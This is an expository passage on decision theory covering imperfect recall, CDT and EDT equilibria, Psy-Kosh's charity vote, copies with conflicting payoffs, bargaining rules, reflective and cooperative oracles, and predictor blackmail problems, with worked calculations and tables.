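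Taylor's framework also covers predictors that work by running a copy of the agent. If Omega predicts this way in counterfactual mugging, an agent asked for the $100 can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it pays, it loses $100 if it is real and earns the real agent $10,000 if it is simulated. An ordinary causal agent that cares about money outside the simulation therefore pays, even after updating on the request. The result doesn't extend to agents that work out what the predictor does, or to predictors that reason about the agent without running it.

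Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, derived a matching result for evidential decision theory with halving. He and Vincent Conitzer published a fuller treatment in 2022, and Tewolde and colleagues restate it as a hierarchy of three kinds of plan:

- A *best plan* has the highest expected value at the outset.
- An *EDT equilibrium* can't be improved by changing the action probabilities at one observation, if the change applies at every visit with that observation.
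- A *CDT equilibrium* can't be improved by changing the action at a single visit, with credences that count visits.

Every best plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse.

Different payoffs for the driver show how a CDT equilibrium can go wrong. Let the first exit be worth 1, the second 0, and the motel 2. He should drive on at both intersections. But planning to leave is a CDT equilibrium, because any intersection he reaches is then the first, and if he continued just this once he would leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also a CDT equilibrium, because he is then indifferent between leaving and continuing. The plan of continuing with probability p has value 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4, so this equilibrium is the worst plan available. An EDT driver chooses for both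 exits at once, so he compares 1 for leaving with 2 for continuing, and continues.

An EDT equilibrium may not be the best plan when there are several observations. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage game. In the first stage, the player may choose left, centre or right more than once without remembering earlier choices. In the second, the player chooses X or Y. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of choosing left, right, X and Y, a plan's expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

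| Plan | Value | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

If the player's policy is "right, then Y", randomising at the first stage doesn't help while the second stage stays at Y, and switching to X doesn't help while the first stage stays at "right". The player has to change both to do better. The policy is a local optimum but not a global one, like the policy that kept the copies at $10 in the coin game.

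An action-level procedure with a logical hypothetical avoids the driver's bad equilibria, because a single output determines what the driver does at both exits. Ranking whole policies helps only in the two-stage game. The absent-minded driver has only one observation, so if UDT1 is allowed to return a probability, it finds p = 2/3 without the fix in UDT1.1.

Oesterheld's result assumes that an EDT agent treats its choices at other observations as fixed. If two different observations arise in symmetrical situations, the agent may treat its choice at one as evidence about its choice at the other. Oesterheld notes that the result then no longer holds, and credits Conitzer with a case in which such an agent accepts a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

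Tewolde and colleagues also show why anyone would settle for a local equilibrium. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no method is likely to do it quickly for every large problem. CDT equilibria are the points where the slope conditions for a maximum hold, so a program can look for them by repeatedly adjusting the plan in the direction that raises its value. Finding them can still be hard, though probably less so than finding the best plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) therefore takes CDT equilibria as its practical target. It also proves that choosing well with imperfect recall is, in theory, equivalent to maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities.

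With several forgetful players, an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the one-visit-at-a-time approach to such games and prove that the resulting kind of equilibrium exists in every finite game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, study how hard it is to find causal and evidential versions of equilibrium. Their examples include teams whose members can't communicate freely, since such a team can be treated as a single agent that forgets.

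### Ten people and a coin

The team reading goes back to Isbell, who in 1957 pictured the forgetful decision maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests. *Psy-Kosh's problem*, named after the forum user who posed it, also involves a group with shared interests, but none of its members forgets anything.

Ten people want to raise as much as possible for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person chosen at random becomes a decider, and on tails, nine do. The organiser tells each person only whether he or she is a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

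Before the coin lands, the group can compare the two plans. A plan of "yea" has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550, and a plan of "nay" has an expected value of $700, so they agree on "nay".

Then one of them learns that she is a decider. Her chance of being one was 1/10 if the coin landed heads and 9/10 if it landed tails, so she now gives tails a probability of 0.9. If all the deciders think alike, "yea" seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, against $700 for "nay". She and every other decider therefore appear to have a reason to switch to "yea".

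Her probability of 0.9 is correct. Over 100 rounds, with 50 heads and 50 tails, the organiser appoints 50 + 450 = 500 deciders, and 450 of them are in rounds where the coin landed tails. If everyone says "yea", the charity receives $1,000 in the rounds of those 450 deciders and $100 in the rounds of the other 50, so the average donation per decider is $910. This average counts each $1,000 donation nine times, once for each decider in the round. The charity receives only one donation per round, so it gets 50 × $100 + 50 × $1,000 = $55,000 if everyone says "yea" and $70,000 if everyone says "nay".

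A decider could correct this by crediting herself with only her share of the donation. On tails she is one of nine deciders, so her share is a ninth. "Yea" is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as 550 to 700.

She could instead keep her 0.9 and hold the others' answers fixed, as Aumann and colleagues advise for the driver. This gives the following expected donations:

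| The other deciders would say | She says "yea" | She says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

If the others say "nay", she should too, so "nay" is stable. "Yea" is also stable, although it brings in $150 less per round. A commenter on Taylor's post observes that a policy other than the best one can look better to an agent after it has observed something. In this table, a decider who could choose between the two stable outcomes after learning that she is a decider would prefer "yea", which would then look worth $910.

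The conflict between a decider's updated beliefs and the plan arises partly because the deciders must agree. If the organiser picked one decider at random and followed that person's answer, each decider's answer would count with probability 1 on heads and 1/9 on tails. For a decider, saying "yea" rather than "nay" would gain $300 with probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and lose $600 with probability 0.1. Her updated beliefs would therefore favour "nay" whatever the others did, which is also what the plan advises.

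Under the original rules, giving the decider a different credence is a less attractive way to fix the $910 calculation than halving was for the driver, because learning that she is a decider is ordinary evidence about a coin. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects more generally to choosing credences to suit a decision theory. It argues that ways of updating on one's own location, including SIA, have their own justification, and expresses puzzlement at people's confidence that combining them with EDT "doesn't work". This objection has some force against anyone who adopts halving only because it rescues EDT, but it doesn't make "yea" a better way to raise money. A defender of "yea" has to say that a decider should care about the average given what she has learned, and accept the lower total, much as someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging does.

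In a private bet on the coin, an updateless decider would accept the same odds as a Bayesian, as in the urn example. For the vote, UDT1 takes the input "decider", keeps the coin's probability at one half, and calculates the expected payoff of each output. "Yea" yields $550 and "nay" yields $700, so it outputs "nay". Because people who are not deciders have nothing to choose, a policy contains only this one answer, and ranking policies gives the same result as ranking answers. Randomising doesn't help either, since any mixture of the two answers averages less than $700.

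This assumes that "decider" is one observation shared by everyone who receives it. If the input also includes each person's name, UDT1 has the same difficulty as it had with the blue and green rooms. An agent who expects the other nine to say "yea" would also say "yea", even without updating, because on tails a lone "nay" costs the charity $1,000. UDT1.1 would still choose "nay" for everyone.

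## Copies whose interests conflict

The deciders in the group vote all wanted to raise money for one charity, and the copies in Dai's game won or lost together. Suppose instead that Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2, and has them play the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy cares only about its own payoff. A policy now assigns a move to each role:

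| Move as player 1 | Move as player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 would like both copies to follow the policy "defect as player 1, cooperate as player 2", and player 2 would like the reverse. Suppose each copy picks the policy that is best for itself, assuming that the other copy will follow it too. Each expects a payoff of 3, but each has picked a policy under which it defects, so both defect and get 1.

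In Dai's game, a copy could safely treat the policy it picked as every copy's policy, because both copies gave the four policies the same scores. Here the copies' scores differ, so that assumption is false. Copies without role numbers got 2 each in this dilemma, so each copy gets 1 less under this procedure because of the role numbers.

### Whose payoff the policy maximises

The UDT1.1 formula, as McAllister states it, contains a single utility function U, which assigns one number to each combination of execution histories. The combination in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates is worth 3 to one copy and 0 to the other, so U can't be "my own payoff". "The best policy" is therefore undefined until someone specifies how much each copy's payoff counts.

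Philosophers call such values *indexical* because which outcomes satisfy them depends on who holds them, just as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. Dai counts them among the open problems for UDT, which assumes that an agent has no indexical values, although people seem to have many.

Two runs of the same program can have conflicting goals. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, gives the example of two copies of a resource-seeking agent that share an environment. The copies push the environment towards different states, so in that sense they optimise different utility functions. One commenter pictures clones called Alice and Bob, each of whom wants dollars in "my wallet". Their code is identical, but they fight over the money because "my" refers to a different wallet for each clone.

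### Choosing before the roles are known

One answer is for the agent to choose its policy as if it didn't yet know its role. Slepnev suggested this in reply to Skalse. He argued that a very smart agent would modify itself on starting up, before it observed anything, and adopt a sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies, each weighted by its prior probability of being that copy.

With an even prior, a policy's score is the average of the two players' payoffs. "Both cooperate" scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. Either unequal policy scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and "both defect" scores 1, so the agent cooperates in both roles.

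If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5, "both cooperate" still scores 2, but the unequal policies score ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. The best policy is then for one copy to defect while the other cooperates. The two unequal policies tie, so the copies need a shared tie-breaking rule, as they did in Dai's game. If the rule selects "defect as player 1, cooperate as player 2", a copy that learns it is player 2 has to cooperate and accept 0, although it would get 1 by defecting.

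To find the general condition, let T be the temptation payoff (for defecting alone), R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff (for cooperating alone). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. With an even prior, an unequal policy beats mutual cooperation when

½T + ½S > R, or T + S > 2R

Mutual defection is never best, because P is less than R. With R = 2 and S = 0, mutual cooperation stops being best once T exceeds 4. Game theorists who study the repeated dilemma often define it to exclude values of T above this threshold, because the players could then do better by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. A one-shot game has no later turns, so a copy that cooperates while the other defects is left with the lowest payoff, S.

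The prior over roles also matters. Suppose the agent gives probability w to being player 1. The policy "defect as player 1, cooperate as player 2" then beats mutual cooperation when wT + (1 − w)S > R, or w > 2/3 with the original payoffs. An agent that was 70% confident of becoming player 1 would value this policy at 2.1, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation, so it would choose the policy and leave player 2 with 0.

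It is unclear what w is a probability of. In counterfactual mugging the coin lands one way or the other, but here both players certainly exist, so w isn't the chance of any history. One argument for setting w to one half is that nothing distinguishes the copies beforehand. Alternatively, w could measure how much the agent cares about each copy. UDT naturally leads to this second reading, though Dai is unsure that the reading is right. If it is, the agent was never purely selfish, and the even prior is a preference for treating its copies equally.

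Copies have good reasons to choose a policy before they observe anything. Agents with identical code reason identically until then, so they reach the same policy without negotiation or enforcement. Slepnev says this "barely feels like trade at all". Every copy also gains in expectation. And an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging already accepts losses after one observation for gains after another.

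The economist John Harsanyi used the same device in the 1950s to defend judging societies by their average utility. The philosopher John Rawls, whose "veil of ignorance" is similar, thought people behind the veil should choose the arrangement in which the worst-off position is best. By Rawls's rule, the copies would both cooperate even when T is 5, because that makes the worst payoff 2 instead of 0. An agent that maximises expected utility can't give this answer, because its utilities already reflect its attitude to risk.

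Skalse doubted that copies were special, because any agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate if conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation would. By the same argument, Skalse said, intelligent agents with different utility functions should be rare. Slepnev replied that copies have a much easier task than agents with different source code, whose trades nobody can yet formalise.

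Chris van Merwijk, another commenter, raised practical objections. An agent may be unable to modify itself until it has processed some observations, for example if it needs an external device. It may not know that it has copies. The change may also require a different architecture, as it would for two human sociopaths who wanted to start caring about each other's welfare. Slepnev answered that he meant idealised UDT agents. Such an agent wouldn't need to modify itself, since it can score policies by its prior whenever it deliberates, but it does need a prior that leaves open which role it has.

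### When the roles are already known

Suppose each copy has known its role for as long as it has existed. Player 1's prior then gives probability 1 to being player 1, so its scores for the four policies are its own payoffs. Being updateless makes no difference, because neither copy was ever uncertain about its role. If each copy picks the policy it scores highest, both defect.

In the original dilemma, the copies can also cooperate in another way. The game is symmetric, so each copy can disregard its number and treat "I am a player in this dilemma" as its whole observation. That leaves two policies, cooperating (worth 2) and defecting (worth 1), so the copies cooperate, as they did when they had no numbers. This requires logical dependence and a reason to disregard the number, but no prior over roles. It can't produce an unequal policy, which would have to assign actions by number.

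Mutual cooperation also has the advantage that both players prefer it to mutual defection, even when they know their roles. The unequal policy at T = 5 lacks this advantage because player 2 gets 0 under it and would get 1 if both defected. The only argument to offer player 2 is that it would have agreed to the policy before it knew its role. A copy that has always known its role can reply that it would not have agreed.

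Even a copy that *was* once uncertain can raise an objection here that it couldn't raise in counterfactual mugging, where the same agent would have received the $10,000 if the coin had landed differently. In this game, player 1 actually exists and receives a payoff of 5. Whether player 2 should count that as its own gain or someone else's depends on how it regards its copies, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

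A shared coin would make the unequal outcome easier to accept. Suppose both copies know their roles before they see the same fair coin toss. Under the policy "player 1 defects alone on heads, and player 2 defects alone on tails", each expects 2.5, so both prefer it to mutual cooperation. The loser of the toss still has to accept 0, but now for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega, which is that the policy had the higher expected payoff before the toss.

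Even an imaginary shared standpoint is a problem for agents that were never copies, because their utilities have no common scale. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but it raises the score of "player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects" to ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15 and that of mutual cooperation only to ½ × 2 + ½ × 20 = 11. Copies avoid this problem if their program can compare "3 as player 1" with "3 as player 2" before it learns its role.

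Oesterheld nonetheless recommends such a sum for agents with different values, in a paper about cooperation across a universe large enough to contain many similar reasoners. He argues that all the collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full gains from trade. His agents have a reason to help even if they know their roles, because each agent's choice to help is evidence that the others will help too. But this correlation doesn't determine the weights, and two agents who set them differently would maximise different sums.

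### Dai's harder game

Dai posed a harder version of his coordination game in which the two agents are identical except in their preferences. Neither can randomise. Each chooses C or D, with these payoffs for the agent that chooses the row:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Play C | 0 | 4 |
| Play D | 5 | 0 |

Both copies need their choices to differ, and each would rather be the one that plays D. If they could choose before knowing which preferences they would have, the two successful policies would tie at 4.5. In the original game, the copies could use any shared rule to break such a tie because neither cared which policy was chosen, but here both care. They get nothing if each selects the policy it prefers, because both then play D, or if each selects the policy the other prefers, because both then play C.

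If the two agents follow any argument that treats them alike, they choose the same letter and get 0. Dai saw no principled way to choose between the two good outcomes. He thought the agents could reach one only through a "jumbles of wires" consideration, some accident of how they were built. He asked for reasoning that would settle this game and also give the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma.

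Nesov replied that looking at the agent before its observation gives a neat explanation when the players are copies, because one earlier agent controls both of them. But in most two-player games the other player has never been a copy, and it is far from clear how a copy that has seen one thing can control a copy that has seen another. He had no solution that doesn't rely on a common past, but he still expected there to be one, since two agents with nothing in common can face the same problem.

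Letting the agents randomise independently doesn't help much. If each plays D with probability 5/9, neither can gain by changing its own probability, and each has an expected payoff of 20/9, or about 2.2. Either agent would do far better by getting the 4 while the other gets the 5.

### Adding a bargaining rule

A bargaining rule selects an outcome based on what the players want and what they would get without an agreement. The best-known is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the no-agreement outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a natural no-agreement outcome is mutual defection, worth 1 each. Mutual cooperation then gives a product of (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1. The rule excludes the unequal policies because they leave one player with 0, which is less than that player would get without an agreement. Raising T to 5 doesn't change this, so the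 rule selects mutual cooperation in both versions as long as the players can't randomise.

It also avoids several of the problems with averaging. The players can know their roles, they don't need a common past, and their utilities don't have to be on one scale. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. These are strong reasons to use a bargaining rule when the players don't share a prior.

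The rule is less helpful in Dai's harder game. If both agents get 0 when they fail to agree, the two good outcomes tie with a product of 20 (5 × 4 and 4 × 5). Tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives each agent 4.5 in expectation, for a product of 20.25, so the rule selects the coin toss if the agents have a shared coin. Without one, the rule doesn't choose between the two outcomes.

Maximising expected utility also doesn't dictate the choice of a bargaining rule. Players who adopt different rules may make incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource.

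### A border between decision theory and game theory

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev instead proposed that decision theory naturally covers only the part of game theory in which all players have the same utility function. This includes Dai's original game, the absent-minded driver and Psy-Kosh's problem, but not the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary expected utility maximisation is the special case with one player who forgets nothing. He believed that game theory would never be reduced to decision theory, and compared the attempt to "going back from Einstein to Newton".

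Slepnev limits his approach to players who have no incentive to cheat each other, such as those who share a utility function. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires some assurance about the other player, which for programs may mean proving theorems about its code. He therefore regards it as "a nice sanity check" that his approach can't handle the dilemma. Before an early paper on programs that prove things about each other appeared, he also predicted that such attempts to go further would produce "a zoo of solutions" and no single best one, and he thinks he was right.

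He would extend the boundary a little, to games in which some of the players can jointly guarantee themselves their highest possible payoffs. In a *stag hunt*, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The hunters have different utility functions, since each wants food for itself, but one outcome is best for both. The prisoner's dilemma has no such outcome, because each player does best when it alone defects.

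Slepnev's approach seems to cover the dilemma between copies that don't yet know their roles if one accepts his suggestion about weighted sums, since the copies then share a utility function. But he finds it "a bit worrying" that the approach excludes even the perfectly symmetric dilemma, and suggests leaving that case to a later theory of bargaining.

Dai's harder game exposes a weakness in the proposal. The two agents disagree over one unit and agree about the other four, yet the game lies outside the boundary. It would still be outside if the payoffs were 5 and 4.99, but at 5 and 5 it becomes a version of Dai's original game, which is inside. This is an odd place for the boundary, because the theory solves the original game with a shared tie-breaking rule but gives no answer when the payoffs differ by 0.01. Slepnev could answer that any conflict, however small, gives each player a reason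 to prefer a different rule, and that decision theory can't adjudicate between those preferences.

### Players who share an oracle

Abram Demski, the commenter who had debated the two button games with Slepnev, thought that giving the players a better way to predict each other would allow more progress. Prediction is difficult here because each player's choice depends on a forecast of the other's, which depends on a forecast of the first. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with this circularity by using an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

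A reflective oracle answers whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p. It says yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Allowing random answers avoids contradictions when, for example, a program asks which bit it is more likely to output and then outputs the other. No definite answer would be correct, but if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs each bit half the time and the answers are consistent. When every player uses the oracle to predict the others and maximises its own expected utility, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Demski took this as a reply to Slepnev because it derives a game theory concept using only individual agents that maximise expected utility.

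Many different oracles can satisfy these conditions for the same programs. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* (Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to choose among them. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma matches the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability p from 0 to 1 is then consistent. A *cooperative oracle* selects a consistent answer that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other consistent answer would make one player better off without making another worse off. With the original payoffs, each player gets 1 + p on average, so the oracle selects p = 1 and both cooperate.

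With T = 5, each player gets

2p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − 2p²

which is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 2.125. Full cooperation stops being the best shared probability exactly when T + S exceeds 2R, the same threshold at which an even prior switches to an unequal policy. But here both players get the same expected payoff, and neither has to accept the losing role.

Pareto optimality needs a restriction on whose preferences count, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one. Counting a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible would make every outcome of the dilemma Pareto optimal, since anything that helped the prisoners would hurt the jailer. The oracle therefore excludes anyone whose output the players don't query. Garrabrant and colleagues call this test of who depends on whom "clunky" and hope for a better one.

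In Demski's proposal, each player maximises its own expected utility rather than matching the other players' probabilities, and the oracle leads them to an equilibrium that is close to Pareto optimal among the Nash equilibria. In the coin game, this would give both copies $20, as UDT1.1 does. Unlike UDT1.1, the proposal also applies to players with different utility functions. In the table below, either player could get the 5 in "5 and 0" or "5 and 4", and the last row allows the players to randomise.

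| Procedure | Dilemma, T = 3 | Dilemma, T = 5 | Dai's harder game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the policy best for its own role | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| Best average over an even prior | 2 each | 5 and 0 | 5 and 4 |
| Nash bargaining, without randomising | 2 each | 2 each | Tie |
| Demski's players with a cooperative oracle | 1 each | 1 each | 5 and 4 |
| Matching probabilities with a cooperative oracle | 2 each | 2.125 each | 2.25 each |

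Demski's players solve the harder game because both consult the same oracle, which determines who gets the 5. But they do no better than causal decision theorists in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium the oracle can select. Their success in the harder game is good evidence that Slepnev drew his boundary too tightly around games with a single utility function, but it doesn't show that the prisoner's dilemma belongs inside that boundary.

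To do better in the dilemma, the players need a rule other than maximising their own payoffs. In *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, each player specifies a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. From the outcomes in every player's fair set, the procedure picks one that is Pareto optimal among them. If each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the only outcomes left are those in which both cooperate with equal probability, and the procedure picks the one in which both cooperate.

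The procedure can also handle players who want slightly more than an equal share. Suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each will accept less, but only if the other's payoff also falls by 0.1 for every unit it loses itself. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability 23/30. With the original payoffs, they get about 1.77 each instead of 2, so they lose something by being greedy but don't end up in mutual defection. If one player regards any outcome as fair as long as it always cooperates itself, every level of cooperation by the other is Pareto optimal. The choice among these outcomes is then arbitrary, and the unconditional cooperator may get anything from 0 to 2. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the question of how a player should define what is fair to it is "wide open".

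Slepnev had been excited about reflective oracles years earlier, but he lost interest when he realised that the oracle would need "a will of its own" that pulled the players towards good outcomes to achieve anything better than mutual defection. He came to see it as one more solution imposed from above. *Distributed Cooperation* answers part of this complaint with a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would select, for any number of players and moves. Copies that each ran this procedure with the same tie-breaking rule would reach the same equilibrium. Two strangers in Dai's harder game would first have to agree on the rule, and each would want the one that gives it the payoff of 5.

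## Blackmail by someone who predicts the victim

Players whose interests conflict can also gain by predicting each other. A threat is only worth making against a victim who will give in, so a blackmailer has good reason to predict the victim's response first. Soares and Fallenstein describe three such problems. In each, the victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market, and the blackmailer is an AI researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict its choices perfectly.

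In *counterfactual blackmail*, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent $150 million each. If she releases it, it stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. She is very cautious, so she releases the virus only if she is sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, an agent that updates on this fact pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus and collects the money. She doesn't release it if the agent's policy is to refuse, so an agent with that policy loses nothing.

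A CDT agent can see the advantage of refusing if it thinks about the problem early enough. Soares and Fallenstein note that a CDT agent building another agent to face this researcher would build one that refuses. An updateless CDT agent that ranks policies before the researcher reads its code also refuses, because its policy then causally affects what she finds in the code.

### Code stolen before the choice

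*Retro blackmail* removes that causal route. The researcher works from the agent's original code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. She knows this and accounts for it in her forecast.

Let d be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. An agent with causal hypotheticals treats d as fixed, since nothing it does now can alter the code she already has. The expected loss is then $100d million under a policy of paying and $150d million under a policy of refusing. Paying is better for any d above zero, so the agent declines to rewrite itself. If it were certain that the virus was coming, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it would expect refusal to cost an extra $50 million. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, since the researcher works from the code the agent started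 with.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove a general result that explains why ranking policies rather than actions makes no difference here. Their agent alternates between acting and observing, in an environment whose hidden state may contain information about the agent. They show that causally intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the same prediction for its next observation as intervening on its next action alone. An intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state, so the later parts of the policy don't affect this prediction.

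An agent that reasons with a logical hypothetical treats the researcher's model of it as another instance of the program it is running. If the agent decides to rewrite itself to refuse payment, the modelled instance does too, so the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. Refusing then costs nothing, while paying costs $100 million. The version of UDT that searches for proofs also refuses, because it can prove that refusing leads to the best outcome, which is no loss.

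### A letter that is true either way

*Evidential blackmail* involves no threat at all. The agent has heard a rumour of a scandal at a company it has invested in. It gives the scandal a probability of 0.4%, and would lose $150 million if the rumour were true. The researcher finds out whether it is true. She then predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain letter, and sends the letter in only two cases:

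- there is no scandal, and the agent would pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse

In the letter she explains this procedure and asks for the money. She is known to be honest, and the agent believes her.

An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there was a scandal. A CDT agent refuses, because it expects to lose 100 + 150s million dollars by paying and 150s million by refusing, where s is the probability of a scandal given the letter.

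The two policies look very different from the prior (losses are in millions of dollars):

| Policy on receiving the letter | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses 150 | Letter, pays 100 | 100.2 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses 150 | No letter, loses 0 | 0.6 |

An EDT agent that ranks policies by the prior therefore refuses. Before any letter comes, learning that its policy is to refuse would tell it nothing about the company. Paying is good news only once the letter has arrived, and the researcher chose when to send it so that this would be true. An ordinary EDT agent could see this in advance and would give up as much as $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

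In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the problem with a rumour of termites and argue that it tests EDT better than the smoking lesion does. Some defenders of EDT appeal to the agent's self-knowledge in the lesion case. That defence fails here because the letter links payment to good news whatever the agent knows about itself, so an EDT agent pays even if it already knows that it will.

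The trick needs an extremely accurate predictor, though. Suppose the researcher's forecasts are wrong 1% of the time, whether or not there is a scandal. An agent that refuses gets the letter when there is a scandal in 0.396% of all cases, and when there is no scandal but her forecast was wrong in 0.996%. Given the letter and a refusal, the probability of a scandal is about 28%, so the expected loss from refusing is about $43 million. This is less than the payment, so an EDT agent refuses. An EDT agent pays only if her error rate is below about 0.2%. Judged by the prior probabilities, refusing is better at any error rate, because paying never prevents a scandal.

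### Two evidential theories for sequences of choices

An agent can take whole policies into account and still pay on receiving the letter. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly. Let h be the agent's history so far, a its next action, o the observation that follows, u(o) the utility of that observation, and π the agent's policy. The *action-evidential* value of a policy is

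V(h, a) = the sum, over all o, of P(o | h, a) × (u(o) + V(h, a, o))

where V(h, a, o) is the value of continuing with π from there. The *policy-evidential* value replaces P(o | h, a) with P(o | h, a, π), so that everything the agent plans to do later also counts as evidence about its next observation.

Their example of the difference involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or it can take its chances and may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten would be evidence of infection, so both versions of EDT recommend against it. A policy-evidential agent reasons from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until a kitten appears, so it goes to the doctor.

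The policy-evidential agent nonetheless pays the researcher, for two reasons. First, its probabilities are conditional on the history, which includes the letter. Second, Everitt and colleagues require policies to be *time consistent*, meaning that the action a policy assigns after any history must have the highest value at that point. Once the letter has arrived, only one decision remains, and the two evidential versions agree on single decisions. Both favour paying, so "refuse on receiving the letter" is not time consistent.

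They consider a similar plan, in which an agent tries to make rain less likely by resolving to do something wildly improbable if it rains. Time consistency rules this out because the improbable act usually wouldn't be best once it was raining. Refusing blackmail is also a plan to do something that will look bad if the blackmail arrives, made in the hope that it won't. To refuse, an EDT agent has to rank policies by its prior beliefs and stop requiring each action to be best by its updated ones.

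### How much of this is policy choice

An agent can refuse counterfactual blackmail without policy selection, although Soares and Fallenstein used the problem to introduce it. An agent using FDT's published formula, which varies one output at a time, refuses because the formula doesn't update on the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares demonstrate this with a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both her and the agent. She can start a program that will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. If the agent's output on receiving the threat is "pay", it receives the threat and loses $1,000, whereas no threat comes if the output is "refuse". The agent has nothing to decide when there is no threat, so the rest of its policy doesn't affect the result.

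Soares used blackmail to illustrate that not updating explains much of what he once credited to policy selection. He said FDT agents refuse because of the effect on the world where they weren't blackmailed, even though they can see that they aren't in that world.

The next table shows only what each agent does when the threat or the letter arrives, assuming the evidential agents are not already certain of their answer. It leaves out the chance to rewrite in retro blackmail.

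| Procedure | Counterfactual | Retro | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Policy-evidential theory | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Policies ranked by the prior, causal | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Policies ranked by the prior, evidential | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT, one output at a time | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Ranking whole policies would matter if a single refusal were not enough to deter the blackmailer. Suppose the researcher's demand is equally likely to reach the agent by email, telephone or post, and she releases the virus whenever she expects to profit. She gains 100 if the agent pays and loses 150 if it refuses, so she expects to profit only if the probability of payment is above 0.6.

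| Ways of asking that the agent would refuse | Chance that it pays | Virus released? | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes | 100 |
| One | 2/3 | Yes | 116.7 |
| Two | 1/3 | No | 0 |
| All three | 0 | No | 0 |

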